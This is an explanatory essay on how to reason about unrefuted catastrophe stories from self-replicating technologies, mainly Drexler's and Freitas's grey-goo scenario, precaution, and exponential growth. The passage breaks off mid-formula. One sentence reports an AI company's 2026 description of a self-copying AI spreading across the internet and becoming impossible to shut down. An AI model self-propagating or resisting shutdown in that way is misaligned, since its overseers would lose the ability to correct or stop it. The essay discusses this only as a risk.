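# Self-replicating technologies and precaution: how to reason about catastrophe stories that cannot be quickly disproved

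## What does it mean that a catastrophe cannot be ruled out?

Self-replicating technologies make copies of themselves. Examples include computer worms and bacteria built or altered in a laboratory. Engineers have also sketched machines that would assemble their own duplicates from raw materials. A collapsing bridge harms the people on or near it, but a self-replicating technology may keep spreading after its makers lose control of it, so a single failure could in principle reach the whole world. For several of these technologies, somebody has described such a disaster in convincing detail, and nobody has managed to show quickly that the description is wrong. How to act in the meantime is a question for scientists, regulators and decision theorists, who study rational choice.

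The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known example in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined bacteria-sized manufacturing robots that would build products by joining individual molecules, and pointed out that such a robot could also build another robot. If it carried its own instructions, could use living matter as raw material, could move around and had no built-in limit, it might spread until it had consumed everything alive. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Drexler's warning that such devices could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario soon called grey goo. Nobody could build the device when Drexler described it, but nobody could immediately say what would stop a later engineer from doing so. Fourteen years later, Freitas noted that no one had yet attempted a systematic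 assessment. Drexler, quoted in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still held that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, though they could not be built with the tools of the day.

Drexler's device is a replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies. The last part of the definition does most of the work. A factory that turns out a thousand robots a day adds the same thousand every day, while a population of replicators grows by a fixed proportion, because each new member joins in the copying. The usual measure of its speed is the doubling time, the time the population needs to double. If N₀ replicators start out and the doubling time is T, then after a time t there are

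N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

of them, for as long as food, energy and space hold out. Certain bacteria, the fastest natural replicators that Freitas knew of, need 15 to 20 minutes per generation. At 20 minutes, thirty doublings take ten hours and turn one cell into about a billion.

Some replicators are also self-evolving, meaning that their copies vary, pass the variation on, and leave more or fewer descendants depending on how well they spread. Bacteria and viruses evolve this way. Drexler's machine doesn't have to, since an engineer could design it to either copy itself exactly or break down. The term also covers systems that modify themselves, such as a program that rewrites its own code. A safety test on the first specimen of anything self-evolving is weaker evidence about what exists a thousand generations later.

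A catastrophe story, such as Drexler's account of the robots, describes step by step how a technology could cause worldwide harm. The story is plausible but not confirmed by evidence. To rule it out, someone would have to show that the harm is impossible, or improbable enough to ignore given the stakes.

### Four claims that sound alike

Debates about catastrophe stories tend to confuse four claims: that the disaster is possible, that it is consistent with what we know, that it is likely enough to act on, and that it will happen.

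Strictly speaking, "it is possible" is a claim about how the world could be. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this objective possibility. "It is consistent with what we know" is a claim about our knowledge. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility, and it holds whenever nothing in the relevant body of knowledge excludes the outcome.

It can be true that a catastrophe cannot be ruled out even if that catastrophe is impossible. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter about polywater, a polymerised form of water that some chemists then believed they had made. The letter contained a warning that polywater might grow at the expense of ordinary water until none was left, and so end life on Earth. Chemists at the time could not rule this out. Soon afterwards they showed that polywater does not exist, so the disaster had been impossible all along.

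"We cannot rule it out" describes the state of research, and it is easiest to say where little research has been done. A person who knows no chemistry can rule out almost nothing a chemist might make. The philosopher John Norton objects to epistemic possibility for this reason. According to Knuuttila and colleagues, he complains that it derives possibility from ignorance and lets people assert things when they would do better to keep quiet. One reply is to count an outcome as epistemically possible only if existing knowledge gives it some positive support. Drexler's robots would probably still qualify, since bacteria already show that microscopic things can live off organic matter and copy themselves. A fear that some unspecified machine might do some unspecified harm would not qualify.

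Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, points out that verifying a possibility is a much smaller task than falsifying it. Verifying it, in Betz's usage, only requires showing that a hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, while falsifying it requires showing that the hypothesis is false, given that knowledge. A possibility that can be verified in a few pages may take years to falsify. Betz also denies that there is any separate way to establish objective possibility. To say that an outcome is really possible is to say that it is consistent with what we know and that our knowledge of the matter is complete in the relevant way, which is a good deal more than most people mean by "it's possible".

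Whether a probability is worth acting on depends on more than its size. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a man who opens a revolver and checks carefully that it is empty. He may then say that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody points the same revolver at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will sensibly refuse and start to talk about probabilities. His evidence has not changed, but a mistake would now kill him. Someone who says that a danger is worth acting on is therefore making two claims, one about how likely it is and one about how bad the outcome would be and how burdensome the precaution.

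A case for precaution does not need a forecast that the catastrophe will happen. People insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. After the AI company Anthropic described in October 2026 how a self-copying AI might spread across the internet, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, treated this as possible without predicting it, telling reporters that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Headlines are often less careful. The 2004 piece on Drexler has a headline about the slaying of "grey goo" myths, but the myth that Drexler and a co-author, Chris Phoenix, rejected was that nanotechnology needs self-copying machines. Drexler had not retracted anything about whether such machines are physically possible.

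### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

In ordinary speech, a risk is anything unwelcome that may happen. Decision theorists also use the word more narrowly, for a situation in which the person choosing knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Almost nothing outside games with fair dice and coins fits this definition exactly, though the failure rate of a machine part with a long, well-documented record comes close.

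When the probabilities are known, the standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new technology brings a gain of 10 if it goes well and a loss of 500 if it goes wrong, and it goes wrong 1% of the time.

Use it: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9  
Leave it: 1 × 0 = 0

On these figures, the technology is worth using. If the chance of failure rises to three per cent, the first line comes to −5.3. The answer changes at just under two per cent, so an analyst who cannot tell one per cent from three per cent cannot tell whether to go ahead. Decision theorists speak of "uncertainty" when, as here, the outcomes are known but their probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely to settle the choice.

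Hansson argues that almost all real decisions are made without known probabilities, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification, though often a useful one. An expert's exact figure does not remove this uncertainty for everyone else. Experts have been wrong before, and for an outsider the chance that they are wrong again may be most of the danger.

Self-copying machines are a harder case. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) observes that nobody knows whether self-replicating nanosystems will ever be feasible, or what they would look like. Risk analysts developed their methods for well-defined dangers from familiar technologies, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb, and here those methods have little information to use. Hansson uses the term "great uncertainty" for cases where more than the probabilities is unknown. Hansson's earlier article, *Decision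 making under great uncertainty* (1996), divides the missing knowledge into four components, and Drexler's robots illustrate all four.

The options may be unclear. In 1986 the choice looked like one between molecular manufacturing with self-copying robots and no molecular manufacturing. By 2004 Phoenix and Drexler were proposing factories of simple robot arms that would be inert when unplugged, a third option that few people had been considering. The consequences may also be unknown, as they were here, because nobody had a design whose behaviour could be studied. It can be hard to know whom to believe when the person best placed to judge the danger is also the technology's leading advocate. Finally, people may not have settled how to value the outcomes. It is not obvious how to weigh the loss of the biosphere against cheaper goods and better medicine, or whether they can be measured on a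 single scale.

The hopes for nanotechnology are also very uncertain. Enthusiasts have promised that it will make solar energy cheap, attack cancer cells from inside the bloodstream and even revive people whose bodies have been frozen. Hansson remarks that each camp clearly sees how speculative the other's predictions are but plays down the same weakness in its own.

Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi use the term "severe uncertainty" and list "fundamental", "radical", "deep", "great" and "genuine" uncertainty as other names for it. But some writers use "deep uncertainty" only for cases where just the probabilities are unknown.

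### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who has to decide whether to allow a technology before its effects are known can make two mistakes. They can restrict something harmless (a false alarm) or permit something disastrous (a missed catastrophe).

| | The technology is in fact harmless | The technology would in fact be disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict it** | False alarm: people lose its benefits | Catastrophe avoided |
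| **Permit it** | People gain its benefits | Missed catastrophe |

A type I error is finding an effect that is not there, and a type II error is overlooking one that is. Scientists guard mainly against the first. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims a new effect, with good reason, because other researchers will build on whatever enters the textbooks. Practical decisions can call for the opposite priority. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Almost everyone would rather delay the flight and find the engine sound than take off and find it faulty. Similarly, a regulator may act on toxicity tests that point to danger without proving it, even though no textbook would yet list the substance as toxic. Hansson thinks it irrational to ignore all early signs of danger that fall short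 of full scientific proof.

Regulators can permit a technology unless somebody demonstrates that it is harmful ("safe until proved dangerous") or restrict it unless somebody demonstrates that it is safe ("dangerous until proved safe"). Their choice determines which mistake they accept when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that two of a hundred proposed technologies would be disastrous and the rest harmless, and that investigators have time to settle only half the cases correctly: one disaster and 49 harmless technologies. The permissive rule would stop one technology and let 99 through, including the other disaster. The restrictive rule would let 49 through and stop 51, of which 49 were harmless. Switching rules reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only settling more cases reduces both, and if investigators settled all hundred, the two rules would give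 identical results.

The permissive rule is especially weak for replicators because it relies on harm appearing while there is still time to respond. The first clear evidence that a replicator can overrun the biosphere might be that it is doing so. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) bases its case for the restrictive rule on this problem, arguing that evidence of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, arrives too late by definition. It proposes that when an action is suspected of threatening severe harm to public health or the environment on a global scale, those who want to take it must first establish its safety to near-certainty. The paper also warns that using the rule indiscriminately would block reasonable risks, so it reserves the rule for extreme cases in which damage could spread and become irreversible.

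That narrows the range of false alarms but does not eliminate them. In the polywater affair, a strict ban until someone had proved the substance safe would have stopped chemists from repeating and following up the experiments, which is how they learned there was nothing to fear. The restrictive rule can also fail to prevent a catastrophe, because a proof of safety may contain an error, or a forbidden technology might have prevented some other disaster. Shifting the burden of proof also has a practical limit. Hansson notes that a toxicologist who lowers the standard of evidence for one chemical should, to be consistent, lower it for the underlying biochemistry too, and take seriously every metabolic pathway that nobody has properly demonstrated. No scientist could redo that much science for one decision.

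Governments had addressed the problem well before the 2014 paper, and in milder terms. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the threat real. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where damage threatens to be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Other versions are stricter. The Rio wording removes one excuse for delay without shifting the burden of proof. A government can comply with it and still decline to act, on the ground that the available measures cost too much or that no real threat exists. The declaration does not specify how much evidence is needed before a described danger counts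 as a threat, which is usually what people dispute about a story like Drexler's.

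## How fast could a runaway replicator spread, and what would limit it?

Anyone hoping to stop a runaway replicator needs to know how much time is left. Solving the growth formula for time gives

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

where T is the doubling time and the logarithm is simply the number of doublings that take the population from N₀ to N. Suppose somebody first notices a replicator when it fills one millionth of its niche, meaning the space and food it is able to use. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so about 20 doublings remain. How long they last depends entirely on the doubling time.

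| Share of the niche filled when someone notices | Doublings left | Doubling time 20 minutes | Doubling time 3 days | Doubling time 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 10 | 3 h 20 min | 30 days | 10 years |
| One millionth | 20 | 6 h 40 min | 60 days | 20 years |
| One billionth | 30 | 10 hours | 90 days | 30 years |

A detector a thousand times more sensitive always gives ten more doublings of warning, which is a decade for something that doubles yearly but only a few hours for a fast bacterium. Slowing the replicator usually helps more, since doubling its doubling time doubles the warning at every level of sensitivity. The replicator also looks insignificant for most of its growth. After half of the 20 doublings it fills only a thousandth of its niche, and one doubling before the end the niche is still half empty.

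### Why people misjudge this kind of growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a few terms of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Nine in ten gave an answer less than half the correct one. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and at 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years. By 1980 it should reach 22,026, which most readers find hard to believe.

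If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people predict as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where β is about 0.20 for tables of numbers and 0.04 for graphs. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers, puts α at 1 or slightly above. In the example b is 1, so the index grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.20 would multiply by about 1.2 and predict roughly 400 for 1980. From a graph, the same person would predict about 180. As the 1978 paper's title indicates, giving people more of the series doesn't help.

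Showing people a falling series instead of a rising one does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students numbers that fell exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct 1980 value is 3. The best quarter of the students extrapolated such series about as well as a mathematician would. In a falling series, the numbers shown already cover most of the drop to the answer. A monitoring agency could similarly report how many doublings are left instead of how many replicators it has counted.

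The coronavirus is a replicator, and two studies from the pandemic found that people underestimated how fast it spread. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose in nearly a straight line, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) tested 122 people later in the pandemic, when they had heard a great deal about exponential curves. They still underestimated growth by a wide margin, and did worst with linear axes and at advanced stages of an outbreak.

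The wording of a growth rate strongly affects people's estimates of spread. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same outbreak to one group as growing by 26% a day and to another as doubling every three days. The correct answer to their question was about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Both groups did even worse when asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent. An earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), found that most subjects put the benefit of slowing the disease below the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth, so underestimating growth can't fully explain why people undervalue slowing it. For replicators, undervaluing slower growth is the more harmful mistake, because slowing the growth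 may be the only measure available early on.

A kinder reading of these results is that people expect growth to level off because nearly everything they see growing does, and they are usually right. A population of replicators could not keep doubling forever either, but whether that is reassuring depends on how large it is when it stops. Someone has tried to estimate that size for grey goo.

### Grey goo with numbers

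Drexler's 1986 warning contained comparisons but no calculation. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than existing solar cells might crowd out real ones, that tough omnivorous "bacteria" might spread like pollen, and that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. According to Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, the idea reached the wider public only in 2000. In April of that year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* calling on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. A later short history of the alarm by the science journalist Roger Highfield, who thought it absurd, goes straight from Drexler's book to Joy's essay. Freitas, in a paper also dated April 2000, cited the essay as one of the recent discussions that made a quantitative analysis necessary.

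Freitas began with the smallest machine that could plausibly replicate. Drexler had designed a robot arm of four million atoms that could place about a million molecular pieces per second. Two such arms and a simple computer would contain about 70 million atoms and have a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, close to that of the smallest cells thought capable of living independently. At that speed, the machine would need about 100 seconds to build a copy of itself. Faster arms might cut this to one second, but they would run so hot and make so many errors that Freitas thought one second was probably unachievable.

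The time also depends on how much material the machines could consume. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, and since the machines would consist largely of carbon, Freitas put the greatest possible mass of goo at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. Dividing this by the mass of one machine gives about 7 × 10³² machines, or roughly 2¹⁰⁹. Starting from a single invisible machine, the population would therefore have to double 109 times to consume the biosphere. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take 10,900 seconds, or about three hours.

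Freitas's own calculation gives 7,600 seconds because it uses a slightly different formula, e^(t/τ), which assumes that each part of a half-built machine starts working as soon as it is finished. Freitas acknowledged that a machine that must be complete before it can start copying follows the doubling formula, and the paper's conclusion gives the time as about 10,000 seconds. The difference doesn't affect the argument. Under the doubling formula, the goo would weigh one gram after 49 doublings, or about 80 minutes.

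All this assumes that nothing but the machine's own working speed holds growth back. Freitas then considered what else would.

A replicator can consume only the material it reaches, so its spread is limited by how fast it travels. Tiny machines without powerful engines would move at about the speed of the wind, say 10 metres per second, and would need about a month to cover the globe from a single release site. Growth also slows once the middle of the patch is bare. If only the machines at the edge still have food and the edge moves at a steady speed v, the patch covers an area of πv²t² after time t, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Freitas pointed out, however, that an attacker could start in many places. With a hundred evenly spaced release sites the month shrinks to three days, and with a million sites to 40 minutes. The time needed for dispersal would therefore seriously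 limit the spread from an accident in one laboratory, but would do little to limit a well-equipped attacker.

**Energy.** The goo needs fuel as well as building material, and living matter would supply both. A square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, with some 10⁸ joules of usable chemical energy, ten times what sunlight delivers to the same area in a working day. Ordinary rock holds almost no chemical energy, so the planet's crust would be safe from machines of this kind. Oxygen would not run short, since burning the entire biosphere would use only half a per cent of the atmosphere's supply. Freitas doubted that the machines could turn all the carbon into copies of themselves, because diamond stores more energy than the biomass it would be made from. But the leftover carbon would escape as carbon dioxide, so the organisms it came from would still be destroyed.

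**Scarce elements.** The machine designs available in 2000 contained between 3.7% and 8% sulphur by weight, while a human body contains about 0.2%. A machine that had to collect sulphur from its surroundings might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Scarce iron limits ocean plankton in the same way. But even if each doubling took 4,100 seconds instead of 100, 109 doublings would take only about five days, and a designer who wanted the machine to spread would look for a design that needed less sulphur.

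**Waste heat.** This is the limit on which Freitas relied most. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such products would release about 100 million joules of heat, unless the designer took special care to save energy. Charging that amount to every kilogram of the biosphere, 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in all, gives 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and the rate at which it radiates depends on its temperature K (in kelvins):

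P = 4πR² × e × σ × K⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, e is a number close to 1 for a dark surface, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. In Freitas's simplified model, sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 K. At 285 K, the planet radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly a thousand times the power humanity generated in 2000. Dividing 5 × 10²³ joules by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

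Goo that let the Earth heat up further could work faster, taking about seven months by Freitas's estimate if the mean surface temperature reached 300 K (27°C). Machines with a replication time of 100 seconds would reach this heat limit when they made up only 0.001% of the biosphere, with about 17 doublings still to go. From then on, the rate at which the planet could shed heat would limit how many kilograms the machines could produce per second, so growth would be linear instead of exponential and each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

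Replicators that spread even more slowly to produce less heat might not keep up with plant growth. Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth.

### How much this settles

Freitas concluded that every scenario he had examined could be detected early enough to mount a defence. He still took the danger seriously, and ended the paper by calling for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living, non-biological artificial replicators, permanent infrared surveillance of the Earth by satellite, and a long research programme on countermeasures.

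Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a long message to a mailing list, welcomed the numbers but not the conclusion. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought the 20-month figure absurd, because it applies only to goo that holds itself back to avoid notice while eating the world. People would notice the loss of New York before they noticed four degrees of warming. This is a fair complaint about the headline number, but the heat limit doesn't depend on stealth. In Freitas's table, machines that release 100 million joules per kilogram can't complete their final doubling in less than about 12 days without bringing the world's surface to the boiling point of water, at which point the chemistry they feed on begins to fail. (That would stop the goo, though hardly in a way anyone could call a rescue.)

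Finney's objection to the figure of 100 million joules is more serious. Every duration in the heat calculation is proportional to that figure, which describes designs that aren't meant to save energy. Green plants already need only 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon. Finney noted that at 10 million, the seven months become three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 million possible in theory, and at that level Freitas's own table allows a final doubling in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas had answered in advance that early machines would be wasteful and that nobody knew how to build efficient ones. That is a reasonable forecast of which machines would come first, but it is much weaker as a limit on what goo could ever do, because engineers might learn to build efficient machines.

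Finney also objected that detecting goo would not be enough to defeat it. One of the defences Freitas outlined would have 10²¹ microscopic robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney could not see how a civilisation could have such a system while attackers could only build replicators less efficient than grass.

One of Freitas's own side scenarios supports Finney here. "Grey dust" would float in the air and build itself from atmospheric gases, using sunlight for power. Starting from one device, it would block 1% of the sunlight after 1.85 days, which is about when instruments would detect it, and all of the sunlight about three and a half hours later. As a defence, Freitas proposed a fine net carried by robots launched from a million sites, which would take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The net might still work, because dust that blocks its own sunlight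 stops growing exponentially and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. But people would have to build the net and put it in place before anyone had made the dust.

By Freitas's calculation, a replicator could cause destruction within hours only if it were far more efficient than any known design and were released in a great many places at once. If either condition were relaxed, the destruction would take weeks or months. Physics does not rule out the shorter times, and Finney thought the question was not yet settled.

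The public argument died down for other reasons. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that a runaway replicator could only come from deliberate and difficult engineering, never from an accident. Freitas had said nearly the same, except about experiments meant to create artificial life. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. Factories that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so a manufacturer would have little reason to build a machine that could run away. In the summer of 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had heard no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. All of these statements concern what people are likely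 to build, and a saboteur could have reasons to build a replicator that a manufacturer lacks.

Self-replicating machines were still hypothetical in 2018, when Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and that some researchers doubted it ever could. They still saw some reason to take it seriously. Cells already build proteins one unit at a time from coded instructions, scanning microscopes can push single atoms into place, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the makers of controllable molecules. None of these is close to a free-living machine that can feed on plants.

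### Why most releases come to nothing

A growth formula that starts with one replicator and a doubling time assumes that the replicator doubles. Most don't. Seeds, spores and stray animals arrive in new places all the time, and the great majority leave no lasting population. What decides the matter is the average number of successful copies that each replicator leaves, counting only those that survive to make copies in turn. Call this number R. If R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the line dies out. A single founder and all its descendants then number, on average,

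1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

which is ten for R = 0.9. A replicator can be very good at copying in the laboratory and still fall below 1 outside it. Freitas gives an example from pollution control. Engineers injected bacteria into the ground to digest toxic waste, and found it hard to get them to move through the aquifer, because the negatively charged cells stuck to positively charged iron oxides in the soil. The fastest-growing bacteria known need the right temperature, the right acidity and the right food.

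Even with R above 1, a small founding group may simply be unlucky. Take a replicator that is destroyed before it can copy itself 40% of the time and otherwise becomes two. On average it leaves 1.2 successors, so a large population of them would grow. To find the probability q that the line of a single founder dies out, note that either the founder is destroyed at once, or it splits and both of the resulting lines die out:

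q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

The solution below 1 is q = 2/3, so a single replicator capable of overrunning its niche dies out unnoticed two times out of three. With ten founders, all ten lines must fail for the population to die out, and the probability of that is (2/3)¹⁰, less than 2%.

These thresholds are a good reason to doubt that a single escaped specimen would lead straight to disaster. They are less reassuring about a technology in regular use, which may escape many times. If each escape has a 1% chance of taking hold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent escapes will. R also depends on both the replicator and its environment, so failure in one soil or host is only weak evidence that it would fail in another.

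Defenders can work on R as well. Freitas shows that they can hold a population of replicators constant if their own total mass is at least

(time to disable one replicator ÷ time it needs to copy itself) × mass of the replicators

If disabling a replicator takes 10 seconds and copying one takes 100, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. This is easy early on but becomes hopeless if they wait too long, because the mass they need doubles each time the replicators' mass does. After ten doublings, they need about a thousand times as much.

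Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that history is encouraging because people have always lived with replicators. People brew with yeast, eat crops and livestock, and since 1982 have made insulin with engineered bacteria. This history shows that replication is not catastrophic in itself, but most of the evidence comes from organisms that either evolved alongside their competitors and predators or depend on human care. Neither would be true of a machine built to digest everything.

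### The problem of descendants

Suppose a laboratory has shown through thorough testing that a replicator's R is below 1 everywhere outside the building. This finding applies to all exact copies, but a self-evolving replicator may produce a different design each time it copies itself, and the finding does not cover those new designs.

The number of chances grows as fast as the population does. Going from one replicator to 10¹² takes about 10¹² copyings but only 40 doublings, which a bacterium with a 20-minute doubling time completes in some 13 hours. If one copying in 10⁹ introduces a change that matters for safety, the expected number of such changes is

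10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000

An error rate that would be excellent in any factory has produced a thousand untested designs. The rate would have to be 10⁻¹⁸ to reduce the expected number of such designs to one-millionth.

Most changes harm the replicator or have no effect, and most of the thousand would vanish, for the same reasons that most introductions fail. But selection favours the exceptions. If one variant doubles every 15 minutes while the rest need 20, it doubles four times an hour instead of three, so its numbers relative to the rest double every hour. As long as both kinds keep reproducing at those rates, it goes from one in a trillion to about half the population in 40 hours. The variants that become common are therefore those that spread well, which is the behaviour the original safety test had ruled out.

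Whether this should worry anyone about a particular replicator depends mostly on the figure of one in 10⁹, which was assumed for the example. A dangerous ability might require only one small change to the tested design, or several together. If it requires two, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per copying, and the first is useless without the second, the chance that both occur in the same copying at least once in 10¹² copyings is about one in a million. If the first change is useful by itself, it spreads, and the second can then occur in any of a large number of copies, so needing two changes gives little protection. To tell these cases apart, a biologist has to know which small changes to the design are possible and what each would do.

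Engineers can design a replicator so that changed copies do not work, which biologists usually cannot do. Freitas and Merkle helped draft guidelines on this for the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, in 1999 and 2000. Under these guidelines, any device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that a single copying error makes the whole blueprint unusable. By contrast, a living cell usually survives a change to one letter of its DNA, and evolution depends on this.

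The guidelines contain two more safeguards of this kind. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine stores no complete instructions and waits for each step to be transmitted from outside, so switching off the transmitter stops the copying. In a "vitamin architecture", the machine needs an artificial ingredient not found in nature. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe if it cannot, by design, survive mutation and does not compete with living things for resources. They wanted the law to prohibit every other kind of artificial mechanical replicator. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were, if anything, a bit too cautious.

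Encrypting the blueprint is a strong answer to accidental evolution, and it shows that copying need not produce the thousand variants. But encryption protects only the blueprint, and a fault in the parts that read or check it could have effects its designer never considered. It also doesn't stop someone from leaving the safeguards out on purpose. For that case, Freitas and Merkle rely on laws and on defences like those people already use against harmful organisms, which they expect to work at least as well against machines. The method is available only to someone designing a replicator from scratch. A laboratory that alters a bacterium starts with a cell that can tolerate many copying errors, as its ancestors have for billions of years.

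## Why can no argument exclude the danger at once?

Freitas worked out why certain kinds of grey goo would overheat or starve, and Finney replied by describing a more efficient kind. Arguments about catastrophe stories often go this way because the critic has the harder task. A single flaw is enough to rule out one design, but ruling out all of them takes a reason that covers every design, including those nobody has thought of yet.

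Checking designs one at a time would take too long to exclude the danger. If a replicator's design involved only 30 yes-or-no choices, there would be 2³⁰ possible versions, or about a billion, and checking each for one minute would take about 2,000 years. The real number of choices is larger, and it grows whenever chemists or programmers learn something new.

Experts usually judge the whole class by the members they know, as a shortcut. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, Chief of Staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well. Nielsen points out that the verdict was not stupid. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together, very fast, two inert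 pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Without knowing a good deal of recent physics, nobody would expect that to destroy a city. Leahy later attributed his mistake to long experience with explosives in the Navy, according to a passage on the quotation site Quotewise.

People remember Leahy because he was wrong, and they forget the experts who correctly predicted that a perpetual motion machine would not run. But those experts also had better grounds. They relied on the conservation of energy, which applies to every machine whatever its parts, while Leahy generalised from the explosives he had handled.

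### Four ways to exclude a danger

A law of physics is the best ground for excluding a danger, since it covers designs that nobody has seen. Physicists at Los Alamos used established physics in the 1940s to refute the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, as Kent recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). But a law seldom excludes a disaster without other premises. Freitas's heat limit also needed a figure for the heat the machines would release, and Finney disputed that figure rather than the law.

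The experiment may also have already happened naturally. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energy, and cosmic rays, fast particles from space, cause similar collisions when they strike the atmosphere. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) multiplied the rate at which sufficiently energetic cosmic rays arrive (5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second) by the Earth's surface area and age. This gave more than 3 × 10²² collisions, against the 10¹⁷ or so that each of the LHC's two main detectors would record over the collider's planned life. Cosmic rays had therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth alone, and some 10³¹ in the visible universe.

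Comparing an artificial process to a natural one can rule out danger only if the two are alike in every respect that matters. For replicators, the obvious comparison is with evolution, which has not produced an organism that eats everything in billions of years. Nielsen shows how such comparisons can mislead with the example of a hypothetical form of water as destructive as the feared polywater. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance could have tried only a tiny fraction of them since the Earth formed, but a person who understood water could go straight to the dangerous ones. Evolution does better than chance because selection keeps what works, but it can reach a design only through a line of ancestors that all survived, which an engineer doesn't need.

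Contained tests suit things that don't spread. Engineers can load a bridge until it cracks and learn what the next bridge will bear. To test a replicator, somebody must first make one, and everyone's safety then depends on the container. The container also makes the test unrepresentative, because it lacks most of the soils, hosts and competitors that the replicator would meet outside. Testers can make the container more realistic, but that makes any escape more serious. They can also weaken the replicator first, for instance by making it depend on an artificial nutrient, but then their results may not apply to the original.

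A record of safe use is what people normally rely on, and with enough uses it is good evidence. Suppose that each release of a replicator has a probability p of ending in disaster, and that n releases have gone well. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, by the usual 95% standard, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand harmless releases are compatible with a risk of about 3 in 1,000 per release, and it would take three million harmless releases to lower that figure to one in a million. Before the first release, there is no record to use. A slow replicator can also build up a good safety record while it spreads, because it fills little of its niche until the last few doublings.

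Tests and safety records are weakest when people have to decide about a first release. Physical laws and natural analogues are available in advance, but using either requires a chain of reasoning that may contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. The report's authors can supply only P(X|A), the probability of X if their argument is sound. The probability that everyone else needs is

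P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

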